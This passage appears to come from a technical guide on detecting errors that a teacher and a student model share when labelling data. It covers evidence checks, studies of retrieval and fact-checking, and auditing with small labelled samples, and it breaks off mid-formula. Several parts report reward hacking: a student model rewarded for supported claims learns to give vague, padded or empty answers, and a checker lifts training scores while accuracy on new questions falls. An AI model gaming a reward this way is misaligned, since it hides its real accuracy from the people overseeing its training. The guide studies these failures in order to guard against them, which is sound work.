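The reader flags 721 agreed answers, 62% of which are wrong. The error rate is 9.3% across all agreed answers and 4.5% among those not flagged. A person who reviewed the flagged answers would find 448 errors, compared with about 67 in the same number of agreed answers chosen at random.

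The check also raises the share of the teacher's errors that the pipeline detects from 20% to 65%. Disagreement exposed 200 of the 1,000 errors, and the evidence check exposes another 448. Of the 352 shared errors that remain, 240 had no evidence and the reader missed 112, so in this example better searching would help more than a better reader.

For other figures, let $e$ be the error rate among agreed answers and $c$ the share with evidence. Let $f_w$ and $f_r$ be the shares of wrong and right answers that the reader flags when it has evidence. The error rate among the unflagged answers is then:

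$$e' = \frac{e\,(1-c f_w)}{1 - c\,\big[e f_w + (1-e) f_r\big]}$$

A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by $f_w/f_r$, which here is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. By comparison, a disagreement with the student was only 1.5 times as likely when the teacher was wrong as when it was right.

Even a strong flag produces mostly false alarms if errors are rare. If the two models' errors were independent, only 200 of their 7,400 agreed answers would be wrong. The same reader would flag 364 answers, but only 31% of those would be wrong. The evidence check is therefore most useful for pairs of models that share many errors.

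What the pipeline does with the flagged answers matters almost as much as finding them:

| Action | Answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence check | 8,600 | 800 | 9.3% |
| Switch flagged answers to the opposite | 8,600 | 625 | 7.3% |
| Drop flagged answers | 7,879 | 352 | 4.5% |
| Have a perfect reviewer correct flagged answers | 8,600 | 352 | 4.1% |
| Drop flagged answers and those without evidence | 5,299 | 112 | 2.1% |

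Automatic relabelling corrects 448 wrong answers but makes 273 correct ones wrong. Dropping the flagged answers instead avoids these new errors and removes only 8% of the agreed answers. Keeping only the answers that passed a check against retrieved evidence halves the error rate again, but removes 38% of the agreed answers.

The example assumes that evidence is equally available for right and wrong answers. In practice, models probably make more shared errors on obscure subjects, which have fewer documents. If evidence existed for only half of the wrong answers, but still for 70% of all answers, the error rate among unflagged answers would be 6.0% instead of 4.5%.

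### Searching only when answers differ

Rowen, an early system that combined consistency checks with retrieval, did the reverse of this proposal. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, built it to reduce false statements by ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. It works as follows:

1. ChatGPT answers the question and writes six rewordings of it.
2. ChatGPT answers the rewordings in English and Chinese, and a second model, Qwen-Max, answers them too.
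3. The system measures how often these answers have the same meaning.
4. If they agree often enough, Rowen keeps the original answer. Otherwise it searches the web, and ChatGPT revises its answer using the results.

Ding and colleagues recognised that a model can give the same wrong answer to every rewording of a question, so they added a second language and a second model to expose such errors. This helps when the error appears in only one language or one model, but if it appears in both languages and both models, Rowen does not search for evidence, even though a document could have corrected the answer.

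Rowen still worked well for its time. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, an automatic judge rated 59.3% of its answers truthful, compared with 47.9% for ChatGPT alone. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 75.6%. Rowen searched for evidence on only 23% of the TruthfulQA questions and 20% of the StrategyQA questions.

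The TruthfulQA figures also give a minimum for the errors Rowen missed. The judge rejected 40.7% of the final answers, and Rowen had searched for evidence on only 23% of the questions. Even if every answer it searched for was still wrong, the judge must have rejected at least 17.7% of all answers where Rowen hadn't searched, or about 23% of the answers it kept because they were consistent.

Ding and colleagues had good reason to limit searching, because irrelevant documents can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. One system they compared, Factool, used outside tools to check its answers and scored only 34.5% on TruthfulQA, well below ChatGPT alone. An evidence check can limit this risk by dropping answers that the documents contradict instead of using the documents to rewrite every answer.

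### Searching when answers agree

ProbeGuard directly tests retrieval triggered by agreement, although it uses the results to decide when to withhold an answer, not to train a model. It extends an existing medical system that, like Rowen, searches only after a disagreement. That system asks one model the same multiple-choice question eight times. If the answers differ, it searches for evidence on the disputed points and tries again, for up to eight rounds. If all eight answers match in the first round, it stops without searching.

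Qwen3-8B's first eight answers matched on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Of these 746 unanimous answers, 100 (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, its first answers matched on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

ProbeGuard runs its search for counter-evidence on these unanimous answers. The model reads up to eight documents and answers eight more times, with instructions to reconsider but to change its answer only if the evidence justifies it. The agreed answer "flips" if it no longer has a majority. Wang and colleagues also varied the documents and the instructions to find out what caused the flips on MedQA:

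| What the model received | Wrong answers that flipped | Right answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence and a challenge | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Counter-evidence and a neutral instruction | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Unrelated documents and a challenge | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| A challenge only | 0% | 0% |

The challenge alone changed none of the 746 answers, so the model was not just yielding to pressure. The content of the documents caused nearly all the changes, which supports the idea behind the evidence check. Across three medical tests, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones.

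These rates are much lower than in the 10,000-question example, where the check flags 56% of wrong agreed answers and 3.5% of right ones. On MedQA, about 14 wrong answers and 27 right ones flipped. Dropping these would lower the error rate among the unanimous answers only from 13.4% to 12.2%. With MedQA's flip rates, the error rate in the 10,000-question example would fall from 9.3% to 8.4% instead of to 4.5%. Even with the highest flip rate for wrong answers, it would stay above 7%.

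A model that reads the evidence better might improve on this. In ProbeGuard, the small model that gave the wrong answer also judges the evidence, after being told that all the assistants chose that answer. But a model that changes its answers more readily is not necessarily better. Llama-3.1-8B changed 54.2% of its wrong answers but also 28.3% of its right ones, so its changes were a weaker sign of error than Qwen's.

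The results are more useful for ranking answers than for a simple accept-or-reject rule. ProbeGuard combines the share of new answers that keep the original choice with a measure of whether the first eight explanations support one another. This score separated right from wrong unanimous answers on MedQA with an AUROC of 0.685, while a count of the original votes could do no better than chance. Wang and colleagues then used labelled questions to choose a cut-off. With this cut-off, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%, compared with 13.4% for all unanimous questions.

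The extra search and answers took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for the original answers. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions and models with about 8 billion parameters, so results may be quite different for stronger models and open-ended questions.

### Using evidence during training

No published experiment appears to have used agreement between models to trigger a document search during training. But several training methods use parts of this idea, and their results show what each part can contribute.

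Chen and colleagues' binary retrieval-augmented reward penalises answers that contradict retrieved web pages. It checks every answer, not just those on which models agree. They took questions from real chats, collected up to ten web pages for each, and discarded questions with fewer than three pages. They then trained two small Qwen3 models on the remaining questions. During training, a larger Qwen3 model compared each answer with passages from the pages. The answer earned a reward of 1 if the larger model found no contradiction and 0 if it found one.

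With Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. Its average score on ten tests of general ability hardly changed (61.6 before training and 62.2 after). Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the percentage of supported claims, but the model learned to write vaguer answers. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, but only to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward.

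The model improved mainly by leaving out incorrect claims. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55% of the time. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, almost the same as before training.

Penalising a shared error may therefore not teach the student the right answer. It could still help the pipeline, because a student that replies "I don't know" no longer matches the teacher's wrong answer, so the disagreement trigger can catch the error.

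Chen and colleagues found their web pages by searching with a reference reply, which an OpenAI model had written in the original chat. A pipeline without labels has only the teacher's and student's answers, so it would instead have to search with the question or look for counter-evidence. Otherwise, an error in those answers could influence which pages the checker receives.

GATES lets the teacher read the evidence before it answers, so the document can correct errors as well as reveal them. One model serves as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it reads a document and attempts the question eight times. If at least four attempts reach the same answer, the model trains on those solutions as the student, which sees only the question. The method also removes solutions that refer openly to the document, since the student cannot consult it.

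The student's accuracy on 50 new questions rose from 46% to 62%, a gain of eight questions. Without the agreement requirement, it rose to 54%. But the reference answers for this test were the majority answers of a larger model, so an error shared by the student and the larger model would count as correct. On four public maths tests, which give better evidence, the average score rose from 20.2% to 35.4%, or to 31.1% without the agreement requirement. Most of this gain therefore came from learning from solutions written with the document, and filtering by agreement added about four percentage points.

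Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's attempts can still agree on a wrong answer. All eight attempts use the same model and the same document, so they can all contain the same misreading. A builder could reduce this risk by having a different model read the document or by adding a second document from an independent source.

For maths and logic, a program can replace the retrieved document. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to TTRL, which rewards a model for matching its own majority answer. A second model turns each sampled solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as five votes instead of one.

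Suppose 30 samples answer 12 and 10 samples answer 15. A sample that passes the check counts as five votes, and one that fails counts as one. If two of the samples answering 12 and eight of those answering 15 pass, 12 gets 38 votes and 15 gets 42. The pseudo-label is then 15, even though fewer samples gave that answer.

On AIME 2024, a small Qwen maths model scored 20.8% after training with these weighted votes and 15.8% after ordinary TTRL. The method beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and test, though often by only a point or two. When the second model judged the solutions without running code, the AIME score was 18.3%, so the second model's judgement and the code execution each accounted for about half of the gain.

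The difference was much larger on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. For these puzzles, the second model translated each solution into formal constraints, which a logic solver tested. Ordinary TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the solver's results raised it to 78.5%. An outside check can therefore make accuracy rise where training on a majority vote would lower it, at least when the check is very reliable.

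The Python check was far less reliable, with only 73.2% of its verdicts correct, because the second model often translated solutions badly. Liao and colleagues therefore gave approved solutions extra votes instead of discarding the others. Discarding them worked less well. They suggest extending the method to retrieval systems, where a search would replace the program.

However, extra votes cannot correct a unanimous wrong answer. If all 64 samples agree, their answer wins whatever weights they carry, because there is no other answer to choose. A pipeline that checks agreed answers must therefore be able to reject the winning answer, which requires a more accurate checker than adjusting votes does.

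## How the evidence check itself goes wrong

An evidence check catches a shared error only if the search finds a relevant document, the document is right, and the reader judges it correctly. Any of these conditions can fail, so retrieved documents are not ground truth, and the check can be wrong just as the teacher and student can.

The evidence check adds less when it fails on the same questions as the two models. Its errors are independent of theirs if it catches the false claims they share as often as it catches other false claims. Failures caused by broken links are unrelated to the models' errors, but a misconception that is common online can affect the models' training, the search results and the reader at the same time.

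### Searches that find nothing, or the wrong thing

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured search and judgement separately in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. They had a small Qwen model check 293 claims, some based on Wikipedia and others from public debate. When the model searched only a small collection of passages that annotators had chosen as evidence, one search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. When it searched the whole of Wikipedia or large archives of web pages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. More elaborate methods, such as planning several searches in advance, did not recover the loss.

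Some of the evidence was missing. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 of the real-world claims, but the archives held all the cited pages for only 39 of them and none for 33. On the Wikipedia claims, the loss came from claims that annotators had labelled impossible to settle. A search through 20 million passages nearly always returns something related, and the model probably treated some of it as proof.

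The system should return "not enough information" when its search fails, but it can also return that verdict by mistake when it has the evidence. In the test with the small collection, it wrongly gave this verdict on 34 claims, and it had all the evidence for 33 of them. For 15 of those 33, the model itself did not reach a decision. For the other 18 it did, but rules designed to block poorly supported verdicts overrode it. In one example, the model correctly reasoned that a passage refuted a claim about Labor Day, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

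*Peerify* (2026), which tests how well models check peer reviewers' claims against the papers under review, also found more errors in reading than in searching. Of 150 errors the researchers inspected, 36% came from a failed search. In 55%, the reader had the right passage but rejected the claim because the passage did not repeat some small detail. Builders should therefore store the retrieved passages with each verdict and test the reader separately on passages known to contain the answer. Otherwise they may add more searching when the reader caused the errors.

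A search can also return a passage on the right subject that does not answer the question. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) asked their system about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup. The system found reports of his 2022 win, his only one at the time, and wrongly confirmed that he had won a second. They recommend checking whether a question rests on a false premise before searching for the answer.

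### Documents that are wrong, outdated or copied

High-ranking pages are often wrong or unhelpful. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions. A model that compared the pages with reference answers judged only 51.7% of them correct, though some of the others may not have addressed the question rather than given a wrong answer.

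An outdated page can support an outdated answer that both models learned in training. It can also make a right answer look wrong, for example by giving a country's population for a different year. Haque and colleagues found such mismatches in years and units. Builders can reduce them by writing the year and unit into each claim and giving the reader the date of each document.

Several documents may also come from one source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Many were agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner. The true figure is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection and so missed many of the copies.

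To test how copies of a news report affect models that read them, researchers showed models false claims about invented people, so that the models could not know the answer from training. With one news report, Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims. With three identical reports from different outlets, it accepted 90%. Llama 3.2, a smaller model, went from 6% to 71%. A note explaining that all three reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model, although Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once it had the note.

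Removing near-duplicates first, as described earlier, is more reliable, but some copies are hard to find. A standard text comparison linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore added a second test based on how many of the names in a report are new. In a simulated news stream, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims when it was given every report. When it was given one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9% of the false claims spread by plain copies and 14% of those spread by reworded ones. The share of true claims it accepted also fell by 2.4 percentage points.

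When the rewrites included invented details, the method worked less well, and phi4 still accepted 34%. The method does not protect against outlets that agree on a false story and write it up separately.

### Misconceptions that the web repeats

The check is least independent when the search returns the kind of text that misled the models. If many travel sites wrongly say that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, a search may return the same sites from which two models learned that date. A careful reader will then correctly report that the documents support the answer. Nothing in the pipeline's records will distinguish this verdict from one on a correct answer.

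In the example with 8,600 agreed answers, the check caught 56% of the shared errors, assuming the documents were right. If the documents repeated the error in a fifth of the cases with evidence, the check would catch about 45%.

Models may also accept familiar errors more readily. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve models answers from outside sources, such as a calculator that returned 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the right answer is 127). Across more than ten million trials, the models adopted a wrong answer more readily if they had already been likely to give it. Errors that matched a model's own likely mistakes therefore did more damage than an equal number of random ones.

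Counting pages does not help here, because the misconception may be the majority view. A source close to the event, such as a newspaper from 1869 or the canal company's records, is a better check. Haque and colleagues' system searches trusted specialist sources first and the open web only if those yield too little. They compared the whole system with a model answering from memory, so their results do not show how much the trusted sources contributed. Searching for counter-evidence, as ProbeGuard does, also helps, because one good source that contradicts the popular answer is a reason to review it.

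### Pages written by AI

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the sites most central in the network of links between sites, and 27.5% on the least central.

The pages that search tools choose matter more to an evidence check than the web as a whole. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the pages these tools cited, an AI-text detector classed about 16% as AI-generated.

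AI-written pages can be more accurate than the pages they draw on. Yu and colleagues had a small GPT-5 model combine the Google results into new articles designed to rank well in searches. It found that 66.8% of these articles were correct, compared with 51.7% of the original pages. The researchers then added the articles to the original pages until the articles made up two thirds of the collection. The articles filled about 80% of the top ten search places, but the accuracy of answers based on the search results hardly changed.

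The greater problem for an evidence check is that sources lose their independence. Ten articles assembled from the same few pages add no evidence beyond those pages. An article that a model wrote from memory may contain the same errors the teacher makes, and if the teacher wrote the article, the pipeline is comparing the teacher with itself.

Yu and colleagues also created misleading pages by replacing facts with plausible false ones. When these pages made up two thirds of the collection, they filled 19% of the top ten places in a keyword search, while a language model that ranked the results excluded nearly all of them. The model may have detected the false facts because it had learned the true ones. If so, it would offer little protection against an error that it shared.

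AI-text detectors sometimes flag human writing and sometimes miss AI writing, so a builder should not rely on them alone. For settled facts, a builder can search pages archived before 2022, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text was rare then. For recent facts, government and university sites are a reasonable place to start because they have less AI text than commercial sites.

### Readers that rely on memory

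Readers make many ordinary mistakes. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) compares models on a collection of tests in which people marked whether a document supports a claim. The best model, Qwen3-32B, had a balanced accuracy of 77.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. On ExpertQA, a test based on experts' questions, no model exceeded 61%, where guessing would score 50%. Newer models may do better, but the 8,600-answer example was already optimistic about its reader, which flagged 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, a balanced accuracy of 87.5%.

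Mistakes of this kind may be largely unrelated to the teacher's and student's errors. A reader that relies on memory instead of the text is more worrying, because it may give the same wrong answer as the teacher and student.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to grade responses against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a false one, so that a response matching the false reference should pass. With randomly chosen replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but a version trained to reason before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

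In this test the model's memory was usually right and the text was wrong, but an evidence check has to work when the memory is wrong and the text is right. Another part of the study came closer to that case. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced the right reference with the model's own answer. The model graded about equally accurately with either reference, so there was little sign that its own error kept it from using the right one. This is encouraging, but models may have had low confidence in many of those answers. A misconception repeated thousands of times in the training data could be harder to overcome.

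Builders can delete the evidence to test whether a model is relying on memory. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, had models judge a claim and cite the sentences behind the verdict. The researchers then deleted those sentences and asked again. If no other evidence remains, the model should answer "not enough information".

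A Llama model with standard training on Wikipedia claims was initially right 96.2% of the time, and it kept 89% of that accuracy after researchers deleted the sentences it had cited. Other sentences may have supported some of those verdicts, but they cannot explain most of them. When the researchers also trained the model to abstain on examples without evidence, its initial accuracy was almost as high (95.7%), and it kept only about 1% of that accuracy after the deletion. However, the extra training made the model less accurate on unfamiliar material. Its initial accuracy on climate claims was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after standard training.

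A second model asked whether the cited passage supports the answer may miss the problem. *Cited but Unused* (2026) altered the retrieved passages so that none contained the answer a model would give from memory. Small models trained to judge support could not distinguish remembered answers from those taken from the passages. For one Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.53, close to chance, when the checker read only the cited passage, even though none of the 35 remembered answers appeared in the passages cited for them. The figure is imprecise with so few cases, but it gives no reason to trust such a checker.

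A simple precaution is to have the reader answer the question from the document before it sees the agreed answer, then compare the two answers. This prevents it from searching the document for confirmation of the agreed answer. The deletion test is still necessary, because the reader could still answer from memory.

### The example with a reader that shares the models' mistakes

Suppose the reader remembers the same wrong answer as the teacher and student on half of their shared errors, and never flags those. On the other half it still flags 80% when it has evidence, so overall it flags 40% of the wrong answers with evidence. It flags 5% of the right ones, as before. These are the results for the 8,600 agreed answers:

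| | Reader with independent errors | Reader that shares the models' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 448 | 224 |
| Right answers flagged | 273 | 273 |
| Flagged answers that are wrong | 62% | 45% |
| Wrong answers not flagged | 352 | 576 |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| Error rate among unflagged answers with evidence | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| Error rate if the pipeline reverses flagged answers | 7.3% | 9.9% |

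Without any check, 9.3% of the agreed answers are wrong. Automatically reversing the flagged answers now makes the data worse, because it spoils 273 right answers to correct 224 wrong ones. Sending the flagged answers to a person is still worthwhile, because 224 of the 497 are wrong, compared with about 46 in a random sample of 497 agreed answers.

The budget would also now be better spent on improving the reader than the search, whereas with the independent reader, better searching would have helped more. Of the 576 missed errors, 336 had evidence that the reader failed to use, and 240 had none.

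A builder could easily miss the difference between these readers. Both might catch 80% of a general set of false claims, so the builder would expect an error rate of 4.5% with either one. The builder has to test the reader on questions that the teacher and student both got wrong, using documents that contain the right answer.

### Questions that documents cannot settle

No document contains the answer to a newly written maths problem. A proof checker can verify every step of a solution written as a formal proof, without relying on a model's judgement. However, the problem may be translated incorrectly into formal language, and a valid proof of the wrong statement does not answer the original question. Liao and colleagues' Python check had a similar weakness.

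Private facts, such as whether a customer's parcel arrived or what a patient's blood pressure is today, have to be checked against a delivery record or a measurement because a web search cannot show them. Records and measurements also have errors, and repeated readings from the same badly calibrated instrument will not reveal its bias.

Documents cannot settle judgements of value. For example, they can report what people think about a policy's fairness, but they cannot establish that it is fair. Developers can ask qualified people to apply a stated standard and can keep any disagreements in the data. Experts can also be wrong, as the initial disagreements in Cohn and colleagues' study showed.

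Many claims mix fact and judgement. A reviewer might write that a study's 20 participants were too few. The paper shows whether there were 20, but someone with statistical knowledge has to decide whether that was enough. *Peerify* includes many claims that require interpretation or evidence from several places, and giving the reader the whole paper did not improve accuracy on its hardest sets. If the pipeline separates the factual part from the judgement, it can send each to a suitable check.

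### Students that learn to be vague

Using the evidence check as a training reward can also teach the student to avoid contradiction by saying less. If it answers that the Suez Canal opened "in the nineteenth century", no accurate document will contradict it. The disagreement trigger may also miss the shift to vaguer answers, because this one is compatible with both 1859 and 1869.

Chen and colleagues saw several versions of this problem while developing their retrieval-based reward. When they rewarded the percentage of supported claims, the student gave vague answers containing trivially true statements or accurate but irrelevant facts. Rewarding the percentage of claims that no document contradicted also led to less relevant answers. When the checking model rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the student learned to write in the style that received higher scores.

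Chen and colleagues settled on an all-or-nothing reward, which gives no extra credit for padding an answer with safe claims. It still gives full marks to an empty answer, so they also penalized the student for moving too far from the original model. When the penalty was too weak, the student wrote very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. They also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

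A falling rate of contradictions is therefore not enough to show that training is working. Builders should also track how many correct claims each answer contains and how often the student gives a specific answer. For short factual questions, they can require a definite answer, such as a year, and count "I don't know" separately.

A checker that works well on one task may also fail on another. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) used Gemini models to choose training examples from student models' answers to questions about images. On maths questions, this raised one student's accuracy on new questions by 8.0 points. On a broader set of exam questions, average accuracy across six student-checker pairs rose by 3.5 points on the training questions but fell by 1.4 points on new ones. These checkers did not use documents, but a retrieval-based reward could fail in the same way, and the failure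 would not be visible in scores on the training questions.

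## Auditing agreed answers with a small labelled sample

The error rates in the examples so far were assumptions. To measure them in a real pipeline, a builder needs to audit a sample of cases using trusted labels. The labels have to come from outside the pipeline, for example from a person who looks up each answer. An evidence check or a third model cannot supply them, because either may share the models' mistakes. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports that a second model re-judged 40 decisions and agreed with all of them, but it does not count this as verification.

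### Why the sample must include agreed answers

Many pipelines send only the disagreements to human reviewers. In the 10,000-question example with an error correlation of 0.5, the reviewers would find 1,200 student errors and 200 teacher errors, but any number of the 8,600 agreed answers could still be wrong.

Suppose the builder also labels 300 agreed answers, chosen at random, and finds that 28 (9.3%) are wrong. At that rate, the 8,600 agreed answers contain about 803 shared errors. Adding these to the errors found among the disagreements gives error rates of about 10% for the teacher and 20% for the student. The formula for error correlation then gives 0.5.

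Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, ran an audit like this at Amazon on 12,726 machine-made labels, which recorded judgements such as whether a product description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. A panel of 21 judges (seven models with three prompts each) checked every label. The panel's majority matched the original label in 88.9% of cases. The pipeline accepted those labels without further review, and an expert settled the rest.

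Counting only the errors found among the disagreements gave an estimated accuracy of 92.6% for the original labels. An expert then audited 400 of the agreed cases and overturned 12. Assuming a similar error rate in the other agreed cases lowered the estimate to 90.5%.

### How many labels to collect

A different random sample of 300 answers would probably contain slightly more or fewer than 28 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 6.5% to 13.2%. This was calculated with Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate for about 95% of samples.

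When planning an audit, a builder can estimate the margin on either side as

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

where $e$ is the expected error rate among agreed answers and $n$ is the number of labels. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels:

| Labels | Wrong answers found | 95% interval | Shared errors among 8,600 agreed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 4.8–16.2% | 410–1,400 |
| 300 | 28 | 6.5–13.2% | 560–1,130 |
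| 1,200 | 112 | 7.8–11.1% | 670–960 |

The margin of error hardly depends on the number of agreed answers, so 300 labels are about as informative for a pipeline with 8 million agreed answers as for one with 8,600.

Even 100 labels can expose a serious problem. In the corrective loop whose dashboard showed an error rate of about 3%, the true rate was at least 14%. If 14 of 100 randomly chosen delivered answers had been wrong, the confidence interval would have been 8.5% to 22%, which rules out 3%.

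If an audit of $n$ answers finds no errors, the "rule of three" gives an approximate upper limit of $3/n$ on the error rate, with 95% confidence. Even if a person had checked the 40 matching decisions in *We Fixed the Scorer First* and found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 7%. To show that the rate is below about 1%, a builder needs 300 labelled answers with no errors.

### Sampling separately by topic or evidence

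A builder may also want to know where the errors are. Sampling each group separately gives an error rate for every group, and the overall rate is their average, weighted by group size:

$$\hat e = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat e_h$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of agreed answers in group $h$, $N$ is the total, and $\hat e_h$ is the error rate found in that group. The 8,600 agreed answers fall into three groups according to the evidence check (with the reader whose errors were independent). The builder could divide 300 labels among them in proportion to their size:

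| Result of the evidence check | Agreed answers | Labels | Wrong | Estimated shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 721 | 25 | 16 | 461 |
| Evidence found, not flagged | 5,299 | 185 | 4 | 115 |
| No evidence | 2,580 | 90 | 8 | 229 |
| Total | 8,600 | 300 | 28 | 805 |

This sample is about as precise as 440 labels drawn without groups, because it always includes the right share of flagged answers. It also tests whether the reader shares the models' mistakes. The middle group had four errors in 185 answers, which gives an interval of 0.8% to 5.4%. A reader that shared the models' mistakes would have left an error rate of 6.1% there, which is above the interval, so the builder has some evidence against that explanation.

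The weights matter most when the sample is not proportional. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examines 1,507 cybersecurity tasks. One model checked every task twice for faulty materials and reached the same verdict both times on 1,400. Reviewers then audited 90 of these, taking a larger share of the tasks the model had labelled faulty. They found two wrong verdicts, or 2.2% of the sample. Both were among the 25 tasks sampled from a group of 149, so the weighted estimate of the error rate is $(149/1{,}400)\times(2/25)$, or 0.85%.

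The true rate could be much higher. The largest group contained 1,134 tasks, and the reviewers found no errors in a sample of 40. By the rule of three, up to 7.5% of that group, or about 85 tasks, could still have the wrong verdict.

Scarinci and colleagues' final estimate has a similar weakness. After the expert had corrected the disagreements, they estimated that 97.9% of the finished labels were correct. They assumed that the label was always right when all 21 judges matched it, because the audit had found no errors in 100 such cases. If 3% of those labels were wrong, which the audit cannot rule out, the accuracy would be 96.8%.

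Dividing a small sample among many topics gives a very imprecise error rate for each. With ten topics and 30 labels for each, three errors in one topic would give an interval of 3.5% to 26% for that topic's error rate. Scarinci and colleagues found error rates of 1% to 5% in four languages, with 100 cases for each, and estimated that they would need more than 1,000 per language to distinguish the languages' error rates.

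Taking more labels from groups where errors seem likely can improve estimates, but it can also make them worse. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared sampling methods on data that people had already fully labelled. Unequal sampling sometimes improved the estimates, but it made them worse when human judgements varied on cases that a model had scored confidently. A model is likely to score a shared error confidently too, so proportional sampling is a sensible default.

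### Finding the errors

A random audit is a slow way to find errors to correct. In the example, labelling 300 answers reveals only 28 of the 800 shared errors. To find more, a builder can rank the agreed answers by how suspicious they look and have people review the top of the list.

Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector that used both models' internal activations to pick out false claims among those that both models' probes had accepted. Depending on the data set, 31% to 48% of the claims it ranked in the top tenth were these shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. On simple facts, the top tenth contained 78% of all the shared errors.

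The detector did much worse on data sets it had not trained on, where its average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.64. On TruthfulQA, among the tenth of claims it ranked highest, 40% were shared errors, barely more than the 36% in a random selection. Its ranking was worse than chance in 67 of 428 combinations of model pair and data set.

A detector that read only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that read both models' activations. Ordinary logistic truth probes, trained to tell true claims from false ones, did better still, with an AUROC of 0.90. The shared errors they were ranking came from mass-mean probes, which are less accurate. This suggests that the best way to find two models' shared errors is to use a more accurate probe, if one is available.

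The more accurate probes also share errors, and these were harder to detect. The trained detector's AUROC on them was 0.73. A simple score, which rates a claim as more suspicious the closer either probe came to rejecting it, had an AUROC of 0.77. This score needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, so it is a good starting point for a builder whose questions differ from any labelled data set.

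Ranked review cannot measure the overall error rate. Suppose 800 of the 8,600 agreed answers are wrong, and a builder reviews the 860 most suspicious. If 40% of those are wrong, the builder finds 344 errors, compared with about 80 in a random selection of the same size. Applying the 40% to all the agreed answers would give an estimate of 3,440 shared errors, while assuming that the unreviewed answers are correct would give 344.

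*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) gives the same warning about its own human labels, because model predictions had influenced which cases people labelled. A builder should therefore keep a random sample for measurement and use the ranked list for corrections. After the ranked review, the builder can check another random sample of the remaining answers to estimate how many errors the review missed.

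### Combining a few trusted labels with many model verdicts

Model verdicts on the unlabelled answers can make the estimate more precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this without carrying the model's bias into the result. For an average, their estimate is:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big)$$

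In an audit, $Y_i$ is 1 if the trusted label shows that an agreed answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $f$ is the model's verdict on the same scale. The left-hand term averages the verdicts on the $N$ unlabelled answers. The right-hand term subtracts the verdicts' average error on the $n$ labelled answers.

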